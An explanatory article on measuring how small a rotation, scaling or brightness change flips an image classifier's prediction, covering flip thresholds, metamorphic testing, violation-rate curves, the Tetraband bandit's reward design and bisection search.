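# Robustness boundaries of image transformations: finding the smallest change that flips a vision model's prediction

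## Image transformations with one parameter, and what counts as a changed prediction

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs the name of what it shows. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog", and someone rotates the photograph one degree at a time, running the classifier after each step. The label stays "dog" until 14 degrees, when it becomes "fox", though a person would still see the same dog, slightly tilted. The angle at which the label first changes is an example of a robustness boundary. Researchers look for these boundaries to learn how well a vision model withstands common changes, such as a tilted camera, brighter lighting or a shrunken copy of a file.

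Such changes were common in the networks of the 2010s. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, turned photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection with 1,000 classes, to 31 evenly spaced angles between −30 and 30 degrees. A standard network of the time labelled 76% of the untouched photographs correctly. Only 45% got the correct label at every one of the angles. Newer models cope better with rotation, less well with changes of size. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested CLIP models, which learn by matching pictures with captions, and the strongest scored 65.2% on a set with varied backgrounds, 57.4% under rotation and 39.3% under changes of scale. (These are plain accuracies, a milder test than asking for the right label at all 31 angles.)

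### Scores, labels and the margin

A classifier is a function f from pixels to class scores. Inception-v3, a Google classifier used in many of the older experiments, takes 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, so its input x is a list of 268,203 numbers. It outputs 1,000 scores, one per ImageNet class. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) uses scores between 0 and 1 and defines the predicted label h(x) as the class k with the highest score f_k(x).

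The label that the model outputs for the untransformed image is the reference prediction. Call it c. It may be right or wrong. For any altered version x′ of the image, the margin is the score of the reference class minus the best score among all the others:

margin(x′) = f_c(x′) − max f_k(x′), over all classes k other than c

The prediction flips when the margin falls below zero, because another class then scores higher than the reference class. In an invented example, the dog photograph at 0 degrees scores 0.70 for dog and 0.20 for fox, a margin of 0.50. At 7 degrees the scores are 0.52 and 0.38, a margin of 0.14. At 14 degrees they are 0.41 and 0.46, a margin of −0.05, so the prediction has flipped. The smallest rotation that flips the prediction is this photograph's flip threshold, written φ*.

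The margin can shrink while the label stays the same. The label is "dog" at both 0 and 7 degrees, but the margin is almost three quarters smaller at 7 degrees. Pautov and colleagues prove that the label cannot change as long as every class score moves by less than half the original gap between the top two. The dog photograph starts with a gap of 0.50, so at least one score has to move by 0.25 or more for the label to change. At 7 degrees the largest movement is 0.18, which is too small to change it.

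### Four transformations and their formulas

A transformation T takes an image x and a number φ, the transformation parameter, and returns a new image T(x; φ). Here, φ = 0 returns the original. Some operations have no natural zero. Even the highest quality setting in JPEG compression, for example, alters the file a little. For such operations, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, reserve one parameter value to mean "leave the image alone".

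*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives formulas for a dozen transformations, four of which recur throughout the literature. In the table, (u, v) is a pixel's position measured from the centre of the image, and p is a pixel's value.

| Transformation | Effect on each pixel | Unit of φ |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | (u, v) moves to (u cos φ − v sin φ, u sin φ + v cos φ) | degrees |
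| Scale | (u, v) moves to ((1 + φ)u, (1 + φ)v) | fraction of the original size |
| Brightness | p becomes p + φ | pixel levels |
| Contrast | p becomes (1 + φ)p | fraction of the original value |

(Pei and colleagues write scale and contrast with a factor whose neutral value is 1. Writing that factor as 1 + φ puts the neutral value at zero.)

Rotation and scale move pixels, whereas brightness and contrast change pixel values in place. Adding 40 to a dark pixel of 50 and a light pixel of 200 gives 90 and 240, so both are lighter but still 150 apart. Multiplying the original values by 1.2 gives 60 and 240, which are 180 apart, hence the name "contrast". But multiplication also makes the whole picture lighter, and several software libraries call this operation "brightness".

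### What the software does besides

The formulas describe an image as a smooth surface, but a real image is a grid of whole numbers, so rotating it in software requires several choices that the formulas don't specify.

Rotating an image requires interpolation because the rotation formula rarely gives whole-numbered pixel positions. Programs usually work backwards from each output pixel, finding the matching point in the original and taking a weighted sum of the pixels around it. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) describes this procedure for resizing. In a 10-degree rotation, the output pixel 50 columns to the right of the centre comes from a point 49.24 columns and 8.68 rows from the centre. Nearest-pixel interpolation copies the pixel at column 49, row 9. Bilinear interpolation mixes four pixels. The two in row 9 get weights of 0.52 and 0.16, and the two in row 8 get 0.24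 and 0.08. Mixing softens fine detail, so the network receives an image that is slightly blurred as well as rotated.

Copying whole pixels also means that angles very close together produce the same image. Pei and colleagues calculated that for a 299 × 299 image, at most 95,496 angles between −2 and 2 degrees need testing, because every other angle in that range repeats an image already tested.

Rotating a square image leaves empty corners in the frame. About 7% of the frame has no source pixel at 10 degrees and about 15% at 30 degrees, and an equal area of the original falls outside the frame. By default, PyTorch's *RandomRotation* keeps the frame the same size and fills the gaps with black. Other programs mirror the picture at its edge. When Engstrom and colleagues trained networks with one kind of filling and tested them with the other, accuracy dropped significantly. To check whether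 the lost content caused the errors, they also added a black border to the ImageNet photographs, wide enough that rotation pushed none of the picture out of the frame, and retrained the network on the bordered images. The network labeled 24% of the images correctly at every angle, compared with 45% without the border.

Some testers crop rotated images to avoid blank corners. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, rotated ImageNet photographs in 1-degree steps and kept only the central region of each. Cropping removes this artificial cue but also cuts off the edges of the scene.

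Brightness and contrast changes have a different limit, because most image files store values from 0 (black) to 255 (white) and software clips anything outside that range. Adding 60 to pixels with values of 200 and 230 makes both 255. Subtracting 60 afterwards makes both 195, so it doesn't restore the difference between them, which may have been part of the texture of a cloud or a white coat.

### Why "10 degrees" can mean two different images

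Two programs can follow the same formula and still differ on all these points, even the direction of rotation. If rows are numbered downward, as in most image software, the rotation formula above turns the picture clockwise, while a positive angle in PyTorch's *rotate* turns it counter-clockwise. PyTorch's function also uses nearest-pixel interpolation by default, whereas Engstrom and colleagues used bilinear.

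*From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (Iglovikov, 2026) compared the speed of eight image-processing pipelines on the same recipes and documented how the pipelines differed. A brightness setting of 0.2 multiplies pixel values by 1.2 in three of the libraries, while Kornia adds 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and TorchVision draws a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. A dark pixel at 0.10 becomes 0.12 in the first three libraries and 0.30 in Kornia. The pipelines differed more on a recipe with an angle setting of 25 degrees. One turned every image by a fixed angle, another drew a random angle between −25 and 25, and a third applied only the scaling and shifting, with no rotation.

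Some of the disagreement arises before any deliberate transformation. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that three common programs decode the same image file into different colour values. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) compared resizing methods with the same names in two libraries and found differences large enough to cause wrong predictions. Shocher shows that reducing an image to half size twice generally gives a different result from reducing it to quarter size once, and that when standard libraries reduced 50 image crops from 2,047 pixels to 255 in one to five steps, a classifier's top prediction changed with the number of steps.

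So a statement like "the prediction flips at 10 degrees" is incomplete without the interpolation, filling, frame and library. If these differ, two laboratories could test the same model on the same photograph and correctly report different angles.

Since φ alone does not determine the pixel values, researchers also measure the pixel change directly with norms. If three pixels with values 100, 150 and 200 become 103, 150 and 196, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is the largest single difference, which is 4. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5. Two images that are close in such a norm look alike, but Engstrom and colleagues point out that images can also look alike when they are far apart in the norm. For example, shifting a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every value by the full 255, though a viewer would see the same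 stripes.

### Comparing the model with its own earlier output

A tester can judge a model's output on a transformed image by comparing it with the correct answer. For new photographs, somebody has to look at each picture and write that answer down, which is slow and expensive for millions of tests. Software testers call this difficulty the oracle problem, an oracle being whatever tells them whether an output is right.

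Metamorphic testing gets around it. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the method to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, and explains it with squaring: a program that squares numbers should return the same result for a number and for its negative. Anyone can check that without knowing the square. A rule of this kind, which links the outputs for two related inputs, is a metamorphic relation. For a classifier and a rotation the relation is

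h(T(x; φ)) = h(x), for every φ within some chosen range

and it makes sense only where the right label survives the transformation.

Spieker and Gotlieb (2019), in *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, applied relations like this to a small network and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. They used 36 rotations, 18 shears and five transformations without a parameter, such as mirroring. Applying every transformation to every image gives 590,000 altered images, and they checked each one by comparing the model's output on it with the model's output on the original. They could have carried CIFAR-10's labels over to the altered images, but they used the model's output on the original so that the method would also work on unlabelled images.

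The drawback of this saving is that the test also counts corrections as flips. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog", with scores of 0.48 for dog and 0.45 for cat. After a 5-degree turn, the scores are 0.44 and 0.49. The reference prediction is "dog", so the margin goes from 0.03 to −0.05, and the test records a flip just as it did when the prediction changed from "dog" to "fox", even though the new prediction is correct. Spieker and Gotlieb acknowledge that the rate at which predictions change can differ from the rate at which they fail.

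How much this distorts a result depends on the model's accuracy before the images are transformed. The CIFAR-10 network was right on 96.6% of its original images, so at most 340 of the 10,000 could flip from a wrong prediction to a right one. The ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues tested was wrong on 24% of the original photographs, so a flip count made without labels would include many images that the network had already misclassified.

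The relation also misses errors that the transformation doesn't change. If the model outputs "dog" for the cat at every angle, the test passes. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that in text tasks, the relation held in about 27% of the test groups although the first output was wrong, and broke in about 11% although the first output was right. The proportions for images will be different, but both kinds of case exist there too. A tester with labels can sort the flips afterwards into right-to-wrong, wrong-to-right and wrong-to-wrong, but without labels they all count the same.

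## Two meanings of a robustness boundary: one image and a whole test set

Researchers use the term "robustness boundary" for two quantities. For a single photograph, it means the smallest rotation (or other change) that alters the model's output. For a whole test set, it means a small rotation that alters the output for many of the images. The two values can be very different for the same model, so a figure such as "10 degrees" is hard to interpret unless the tester says which one it is.

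### The flip threshold of a single image

For an image x, the flip threshold is

φ*(x) = inf { |φ| : h(T(x; φ)) ≠ h(x) }

In words: collect every parameter value at which the model's label differs from the reference prediction, ignore the signs, and take the lower end of the collection. The abbreviation "inf" stands for infimum, the largest number that no member of the set falls below. The definition needs an infimum because a set of angles may have no smallest member. Suppose the dog photograph's margin is exactly zero at 13.6 degrees and negative at every larger angle. The prediction flips at 13.7 degrees, at 13.61 and at 13.601, but not at 13.6 itself, so no flipping angle is the smallest. The infimum is 13.6 all the same. (A sweep in whole degrees would give 14.)

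*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) gives a definition of the same form for any kind of pixel change. It measures the size of a change by its ℓ∞ norm, while the formula above uses degrees.

The absolute value |φ| treats left and right turns of the same size as equal, but a model may respond to them differently. The tester in the opening example turned the dog photograph in only one direction. If the label changes after 14 degrees in that direction and after 9 degrees in the other, φ* is 9. Reporting both numbers is better, because the smaller one alone doesn't show how much further the photograph can turn the other way before the label changes. The two directions can differ even more with brightness, because brightening a snow scene clips most of its pixels, while darkening it by the same amount doesn't. With scale, φ = −0.5 halves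 the image and φ = 0.5 enlarges it by half, which most people wouldn't consider equal changes.

For some images, the prediction never flips. The set in the definition is then empty, and its infimum is infinity by convention. A tester who stops at 30 degrees without seeing a flip knows only that φ* is above 30, and can't tell whether the prediction would flip at 31 degrees or never.

### Violation rate and share already flipped

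A test set has many flip thresholds, and there are two natural ways to count the flips at a given angle. Take four invented images that a tester turns in one direction, from 0 to 30 degrees:

| Image | Angles at which the prediction is flipped | Flip threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 degrees and above | 4 |
| B | 6 to 8 degrees, and again from 20 | 6 |
| C | 12 degrees and above | 12 |
| D | none up to 30 | above 30 |

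The violation rate V(φ) is the share of images whose prediction is flipped at exactly φ. The share already flipped, F(φ), is the share whose flip threshold is φ or less.

| Angle | Flipped at this angle | V | Flipped here or earlier | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | 1/4 | A | 1/4 |
| 7 | A, B | 2/4 | A, B | 2/4 |
| 10 | A | 1/4 | A, B | 2/4 |
| 15 | A, C | 2/4 | A, B, C | 3/4 |
| 25 | A, B, C | 3/4 | A, B, C | 3/4 |

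At 10 degrees the violation rate is 1/4, although two of the four images have already flipped once. The numbers differ because image B's prediction went back to the original label after 8 degrees.

V(φ) ≤ F(φ) at every angle, because an image that is flipped at φ has a threshold of φ or less and is therefore included in both. The two are equal at φ exactly when every image with a threshold up to φ is still flipped there. They are equal over the whole range if no image recovers.

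A tester can't work out F from the violation rates alone. In the table, V is 2/4 at both 7 and 15 degrees. Images A and B flip at 7 degrees, and A and C flip at 15, so three of the four images have flipped by 15 degrees and F is 3/4. If A and B had flipped at both angles, V would be the same but F would be 2/4. The violation rates only show that F is at least the highest rate among the angles tested so far and at most the sum of those rates.

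The violation rate at 10 degrees is the relevant figure for a camera mounted exactly 10 degrees off level. For a hand-held camera that may tilt by up to 10 degrees, the relevant figure is F, which gives the share of scenes in which some tilt in that range would change the output.

The gap can be large in real networks. In the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, the standard CIFAR-10 network misclassified 24.6% of images after one random rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction, but 75.3% were misclassified at one or more of the 31 angles tested. On ImageNet, the figures were 32.1% and 55%. These figures count errors against the correct labels, including errors on the unrotated images. Part of the gap arises because a random angle is often smaller than an image's threshold, which doesn't involve recovery. But recovery also occurs. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles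 that caused errors for 50 ImageNet photographs, the angles lay in separate stretches with correct predictions in between, like those of image B.

Those networks date from 2017, but newer models also recover. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, tested MedGemma, a medical model that answers questions about images. They took images it had first answered correctly and put each through 14 levels of increasing blur or noise. The last level was a completely black picture. Some answers recovered along the way, and others switched back and forth.

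Recovery also makes the violation rate an awkward summary of a range. Liu and colleagues propose several conditions for a robustness measure, including that widening the range of permitted changes must never make a model appear more robust. The share already flipped meets this condition, but the violation rate at the end of the range may not. In the example, extending the range from 7 to 10 degrees lowers the violation rate from 2/4 to 1/4, as if the model had improved.

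The flip threshold doesn't account for anything beyond the first flip. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) shows that, for classifiers in general, the shortest distance to a changed prediction isn't enough to determine how robust the prediction is. Images B and C illustrate this. Suppose a camera's tilt is equally likely to be any angle between 0 and 30 degrees. B is flipped over 12 of those degrees, so its chance of a changed label is 40%. C is flipped over 18 of them, so its chance is 60%, even though its threshold is twice B's. If the tilt never exceeds 10 degrees, the order reverses, with a 20% chance for B and none for C.

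Comparing models at a single angle carries a similar risk. Suppose a second model has flip thresholds of 3, 5, 20 and 25 degrees on the same four images. At 5 degrees, 2/4 of its predictions have flipped, against 1/4 for the first model, so the first model is more robust. At 15 degrees the second model is more robust, because it is still at 2/4 while the first has reached 3/4. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) therefore proposed plotting robustness to pixel changes of any kind as a curve over all sizes of change. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) showed that choosing a single size can heavily bias the ranking of models, and recommended the curves as the standard tool.

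### Why the average threshold misleads

We can't calculate the average flip threshold for a test set that includes image D, because D has no known threshold. The same problem arises in survival analysis, the study of how long it takes for an event such as a death or a machine breakdown to happen, because some patients are still alive when a study ends. *Metaparametric Neural Networks for Survival Analysis* (2021) uses the usual term "censored" for an event that does not occur within the observed period. Here the angle takes the place of time, and D is censored at 30 degrees.

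Leaving D out gives an average of (4 + 6 + 12) / 3, or 7.3 degrees. *Neural Frailty Machine* (2023) notes that discarding censored observations biases the estimates. Here the average is too low because the discarded images are the most robust ones. The average can also rise when the model gets worse. Suppose an update to the model leaves the results for A, B and C unchanged but makes D flip at 28 degrees. The average rises from 7.3 to 12.5 degrees because D is now included.

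Entering D as 30 avoids that reversal and gives an average of 13 degrees. But the average then depends on where the tester stopped. If the tester continues to 60 degrees and D still doesn't flip, the average becomes 20.5 for the same model and images.

Bastani and colleagues address this problem by choosing a limit and reporting two numbers. Adversarial frequency (F) is the share of inputs whose thresholds lie within the limit. Adversarial severity is the average threshold of those inputs only. With a limit of 10 degrees, the example has a frequency of 2/4 and a severity of 5 degrees. With a limit of 30 degrees, it has a frequency of 3/4 and a severity of 7.3 degrees. This severity is the same biased average as before, but the harmful update now shows up in the frequency, which rises from 3/4 to 4/4. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency usually more important, and use severity to separate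 networks with similar frequencies.

*Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) describes severity without a limit, as the expected smallest distance from an input to one with a different prediction. That works for arbitrary pixel changes, because enough of them will turn any picture into a picture of something else. But rotating an image may never change its prediction, and if this happens with even one image in the test set, the expected threshold is infinite.

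The median is safer because in the example it is 9 degrees, halfway between 6 and 12, whether D flips at 31 degrees or never. It can be computed whenever more than half of the images flip within the tested range. The curve F needs no correction up to 30 degrees, since the tester has rotated every image that far and knows which ones have flipped.

Images like D can make up a large part of a test set. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested driving models under eight kinds of perturbation. None of the eight caused a flip in 26.5% of the video clips, while all eight did in 2.5%. An average over such a set combines clips that rarely flip with clips that flip under almost any perturbation. The paper also found that two perturbations with the same average error can differ in how often they lead to severe failures.

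### A boundary for the whole test set

Spieker and Gotlieb use "robustness boundary" in the other sense. They look for the parameter setting that changes the test image as little as possible but is most likely to reveal a fault. For their classifier, a fault is a changed prediction.

These two aims usually conflict. The smallest rotation Spieker and Gotlieb consider is 5 degrees, while the one most likely to change a prediction will tend to be among the largest. Choosing one angle means deciding how many extra flipped predictions would justify another 5 degrees of rotation. They built this decision into the scoring of their tool, Tetraband.

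Tetraband relies on a contextual bandit. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler in front of a row of slot machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between trying out machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets some information before each turn, which may show that a different machine is best this time. For Tetraband, the machines are the available rotations, the information is a description of the image, and the payout is a reward for a changed prediction. One turn with the CIFAR-10 classifier goes as follows:

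1. Tetraband takes an image from the test set.
2. ResNet-18, a ready-made image network with its last layer removed, converts the image into 512 numbers that describe its content.
3. A small neural network with 16 hidden neurons uses these numbers to estimate which rotation will pay best. Tetraband usually applies that rotation, but in 10% of turns it picks one at random, so that it keeps gathering evidence about the others.
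4. The classifier under test labels the rotated image.
5. Tetraband compares this label with the label for the original image. If they differ, it pays out the reward for that rotation.
6. The small network adjusts its weights to fit the result.

The 36 rotations run from −90 to 90 degrees in steps of 5, leaving out 0. The 18 shears, which slant the picture sideways, run from −45 to 45 degrees in the same steps. The reward for a flip is 10,000 at 5 degrees in either direction and halves with each further step. It is 5,000 at 10 degrees, about 39 at 45 degrees, and less than 0.1 at 90 degrees.

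Tetraband learns which rotation angles tend to flip the prediction on images with similar descriptions. It never measures the flip threshold of any particular image, because it tries only one rotation per image in each pass through the test set. Even a rough estimate would require trying several angles on the same image.

### Choosing among seven transformations

Spieker and Gotlieb ran two experiments with Tetraband, and only one of them concerns boundaries. The other tested which of seven transformations cause the most failures. The main bandit chose among blurring, mirroring left to right, flipping upside down, removing colour, inverting colour, rotating and shearing, and if it chose rotation or shear, another bandit chose the angle. The main bandit earned 1 point for any failure, however large the change. Spieker's code on GitHub (HelgeS/Tetraband) has separate "rotation" and "shear"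 configurations for the boundary experiment, and a "hierarchical" configuration that combines the choice of transformation with the choice of angle.

In the exhaustive test used for comparison, flipping the picture upside down made the network misclassify 51.1% of the images, a 30-degree rotation 40.4% and mirroring only 3.1%. The error rate also varied widely by type of object. After a 30-degree rotation, the network misclassified 69.0% of the deer but 17.7% of the cats. Given these differences, a description of the image should help predict which changes will cause errors.

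Tetraband found damaging changes more often than random selection did. The classifier's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 72.9% after randomly chosen transformations, and to 54.0% after those Tetraband chose. The other system tested was an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. On 5,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of images with labelled objects, the detector's precision fell from 54.3% to 36.3% with random choices and to 23.1% with Tetraband's.

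Tetraband took 0.1 seconds per test image with the classifier, compared with 0.06 seconds for random selection. Trying all 59 settings on 10,000 images at 0.06 seconds each would take nearly ten hours, while one pass of Tetraband takes about 17 minutes. These figures support using Tetraband to find failures quickly, but they don't show that it locates a boundary. The most damaging of the seven changes, flipping a picture upside down, has no size to minimise.

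### The boundary experiment

For the boundary experiment, Spieker and Gotlieb tested rotation and shear in separate runs and let the bandit choose only the angle. Each run went through the test set once, and they averaged the results of ten runs. Testing rotation exhaustively on the classifier takes 360,000 rotated images, while one run of Tetraband takes 10,000. They compared Tetraband only with exhaustive testing, not with random selection.

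Spieker and Gotlieb plot the violation rate against the angle. For the classifier, the rate rose with the size of the rotation, and rotations of 10 degrees or more changed the label for more than 10% of the images. They point out that a camera could easily tilt that far. Since V can't exceed F, the share of images that flip somewhere between 0 and 10 degrees is at least as large as the violation rate at 10 degrees. Tetraband's curve followed the exhaustive one closely. The match was better than in the experiment with seven transformations, where the curves diverged at the largest angles.

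The object detector failed much more often than the classifier, even after small rotations, but failure was defined differently for it. Almost any rotation slightly changes the detector's list of boxes and labels, so counting every difference as a failure would be useless. Spieker and Gotlieb instead score the detector's boxes against the marked objects before and after the rotation, and record a failure if the score drops by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test needs labelled images, unlike the classifier's, and it doesn't count an improvement as a failure. Spieker and Gotlieb warn against comparing the two systems directly, since the detector was less accurate to begin with and its score is more sensitive to small changes.

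Some of the detector's failures may come from the marked boxes, which in COCO are upright rectangles. If software turns a square box by 5 degrees and draws a new upright box around it, the new box is 17% larger in area. A ball looks the same after the turn, so a perfectly tight box around it would overlap with the new marked box by only 85%. The score averages over ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%, and the tight box would fail the two strictest. A perfect detector would then lose 0.2 points, four times the permitted drop. How much this affects the reported curve depends on how the software redraws the boxes.

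### How the reward sets the boundary

Under Tetraband's scoring, a bandit that can't tell the images apart gets an average reward at each angle equal to the violation rate there times the reward for a violation. The table uses invented violation rates of 2, 5, 8 and 11 percent, and compares halving the reward at each step with dividing it by 1.5.

| Rotation | Violation rate | Reward when halved | Average payoff | Reward when divided by 1.5 | Average payoff |
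|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 2% | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 10 degrees | 5% | 5,000 | **250** | 6,667 | 333 |
| 15 degrees | 8% | 2,500 | 200 | 4,444 | **356** |
| 20 degrees | 11% | 1,250 | 138 | 2,963 | 326 |

The best choice is 10 degrees with halving and 15 degrees with division by 1.5, although the model, the images and the violation rates are the same.

Another step of rotation increases the payoff only if it multiplies the violation rate by more than the divisor applied to the reward. In the table, the rate grows by a factor of 2.5 from 5 to 10 degrees, by 1.6 from 10 to 15, and by 1.375 from 15 to 20. The best of the four angles is therefore 10 degrees for any divisor between 1.6 and 2.5, 5 degrees for a divisor above 2.5, and 20 degrees for one below 1.375. The starting reward of 10,000 does not affect which angle is best, because it multiplies every payoff equally.

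Halving penalizes large rotations so heavily that it rules out most of the range in advance. If 2% of images flip at 5 degrees, that angle scores 200 on average. A flip at 35 degrees scores 156, so 35 degrees would score lower than 5 even if it flipped every image in the test set. The same is true of all larger angles, so 24 of the 36 rotations could never be chosen as the boundary.

The penalty for larger angles also depends on the spacing of the angles. If a tester switched from steps of 5 degrees to steps of 1 degree for more precision, and still halved the reward at each step, a change of 5 degrees would divide the reward by 32 instead of 2. The boundary would probably move to a smaller angle simply because the grid was finer.

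The real Tetraband can use the 512 numbers to choose different angles for different images, so its choices depend less on the exact reward for each angle. A bandit that could predict perfectly which angles flip each image would always choose the smallest of them, since that one earns the most under any reward that shrinks with size. Its choices would be the flip thresholds of the individual images, to within the 5-degree steps, whatever the exact rewards were. An uncertain bandit risks earning nothing when it chooses a small angle, and the reward determines how much of that risk is worth taking. Where Tetraband falls between the two extremes depends on how well the 512 numbers predict a flip.

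### What the violation curve adds

This objection applies to a single "best" angle, but Tetraband also estimates the whole violation curve. The violation rate at 10 degrees depends on the model and the test set, whatever reward the tester chooses. Someone who disagrees with the halving rule can ignore it and read the curve. Spieker and Gotlieb report in *Learning to Generate Fault-revealing Test Cases in Metamorphic Testing* (2021) that the method finds the same failure rate and distribution as exhaustive testing, with fewer tests.

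It's a good reply, but the reward still affects how accurately Tetraband can estimate the curve. The bandit uses most of its turns on the angles with high estimated rewards. The random turns alone, 10% of 10,000, give each of the 36 rotations about 28 tests in a run. At a true violation rate of 10%, an estimate from 28 tests has a typical error of nearly 6 percentage points. Spreading all 10,000 tests evenly would give each rotation about 278 tests and reduce the typical error to below 2 points. Averaging ten runs, as Spieker and Gotlieb did, makes up for much of this but takes ten times as many tests.

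A tool that chooses its own tests can also overestimate the failure rate. If Tetraband applies a 10-degree rotation mainly to images whose predictions are likely to flip at that angle, the failure rate it measures there will be higher than the rate for the whole test set. Spieker and Gotlieb found a similar effect in their experiment with seven transformations, where violation rates were higher with Tetraband than with exhaustive testing for every transformation except rotation. Choosing tests this way helps to find failures but biases an estimate of the curve, so a tester who mainly wants the curve would do better to pick the angles at random, independently of the images.

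### Boundaries without a built-in price

Newer search tools treat the size of the change and the damage it does as two separate goals, so the tester doesn't have to set in advance how much one counts against the other. They look for a Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on both goals. All four rotations in the reward table are on such a front, since each larger angle flips more images. If 25 degrees flipped only 10% of the images, it would not be on the front, because 20 degrees is a smaller change and flips 11%. The tester can decide how much rotation is acceptable after seeing the whole front.

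*Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of this kind called MetaVLM. For each image, MetaVLM searches for combinations of six transformations that keep the image close to the original but change the model's output as much as possible. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best combinations, mixes them and alters them slightly over many rounds. It allows only small changes, with rotations of at most 5 degrees, so everything it explores lies within Tetraband's first step.

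Yousaf and colleagues tested MetaVLM on 30 underwater photographs with two vision-language models, CLIP and BLIP. They had BLIP list and count the objects in each photograph. They compared MetaVLM's fronts with those from random search. With CLIP, MetaVLM did significantly better on 16 photographs and worse on one. With BLIP, it did better on 11 and worse on 7. Random search often did well enough with BLIP because BLIP's output was so easy to change. A single randomly chosen transformation changed at least one of its object counts in 37.8% of attempts. Of the single transformations that MetaVLM settled on, 92.8% did so.

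Another team with members at Simula applied the idea to robots that take old laptops apart. In *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) searched for small patches of altered colour that would make a detector miss or misjudge the screws. They tried to lower the detector's confidence and shift its boxes out of position while keeping the patch small and faint. Between 10.4% and 26.3% of their patches caused failures, compared with 1.5% to 9.9% of those from random search, and their patches were also smaller or fainter.

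A Pareto front gives the tester a list of options, but a safety requirement or a comparison table may need one number. Another way to get one is to fix a level of damage and report the first angle that reaches it. Hao and Floresca do the same with blur and noise on medical images. Their "breaking threshold" is the first level at which the share of confident, correct answers falls to what a model would score by always giving the most common answer, which is one half if there are two equally common answers. If the share never falls that far, they assign no threshold.

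A rule like this also involves a choice, and Hao and Floresca note that the result depends on the statistic and reference level they use. But a reader can judge "the first angle at which half the predictions are flipped" more easily than a reward that halves every 5 degrees. The word "first" is needed because the violation rate can reach one half more than once. Among the four example images, the rate reaches one half at 6 degrees, drops back after 8 when B recovers, and reaches one half again at 12. Hao and Floresca therefore describe their threshold as a first crossing, not as a point of no return.

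## Searching along one parameter for the first flip

A tester has to rotate a photograph by 14 degrees and run the model on the result to learn whether the model's prediction flips at that angle. Each run of the model is called a query. The range from 0 to 30 degrees contains infinitely many angles, so a search method has to choose which ones to query.

A flip at 14 degrees proves that φ*, the smallest angle that flips the prediction, is at most 14. Unflipped predictions at a hundred smaller angles don't prove that φ* is 14, because the prediction may flip between two of them. A search that relies only on queries can therefore overestimate φ*, which makes the model look more robust than it is, but it can't underestimate φ* except through rounding.

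### Sweep and bisection

A sweep, or grid search, tests angles at a fixed spacing s:

1. Run the model on the original image and record the reference prediction.
2. Rotate the original by s, then by 2s, 3s and so on, and run the model each time.
3. Stop at the first angle where the label differs from the reference prediction, or at the end of the range.

Each rotation starts from the original, because rotating a copy that has already been through interpolation would blur it again.

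Bisection needs an angle at which the prediction has already flipped:

1. Check that the prediction flips at the upper end of the range. Call this angle "high", and call 0 degrees "low".
2. Test the angle halfway between low and high.
3. If the prediction flips there, this angle becomes the new high. If not, it becomes the new low.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until low and high are close enough together.

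Bisection needs far fewer queries than a sweep because each query halves the remaining interval. The counts below are for a range of 30 degrees and exclude the queries for the reference prediction and the upper end.

| Resolution | Sweep over the whole range | Bisection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 30 | 5 |
| 0.1 degrees | 300 | 9 |
| 0.01 degrees | 3,000 | 12 |

Since φ* ignores the sign of the angle, the tester has to search once in each direction and keep the smaller result.

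The difference in running time is smaller than the table suggests. A graphics card can process many images of a sweep at once, while each step of a bisection has to wait for the one before. Pei and colleagues timed VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014, at 103.9 milliseconds per image one at a time and 5.9 milliseconds in batches. At those speeds, 3,000 sweep queries take about 18 seconds and 12 bisection queries take 1.2. (A tester with many photographs can batch the bisections as well, by sending one query from each photograph at a time.)

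Throughout a bisection, the prediction is unflipped at the low angle and flipped at the high angle, so the method always finds a crossing between them. It is guaranteed to find the first crossing only if we assume that the prediction, once flipped, stays flipped at every larger angle. An unflipped prediction at 15 degrees rules out flips at smaller angles only under this assumption.

### A first flip that bisection misses

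Suppose a photograph's prediction flips between 7 and 8 degrees, returns to the original label, and flips again at every angle above 21. Its flip threshold is 7. Bisection between 0 and 30 degrees starts like this:

| Query | Angle | Flipped? | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | no | 15 to 30 |
| 2 | 22.5 | yes | 15 to 22.5 |
| 3 | 18.75 | no | 18.75 to 22.5 |
| 4 | 20.625 | no | 20.625 to 22.5 |
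| 5 | 21.5625 | yes | 20.625 to 21.5625 |

After 12 queries, the search has narrowed the interval to between 20.999 and 21.006 degrees. The prediction does flip within this interval, but the reported threshold is three times too large because the first flip occurs at a smaller angle.

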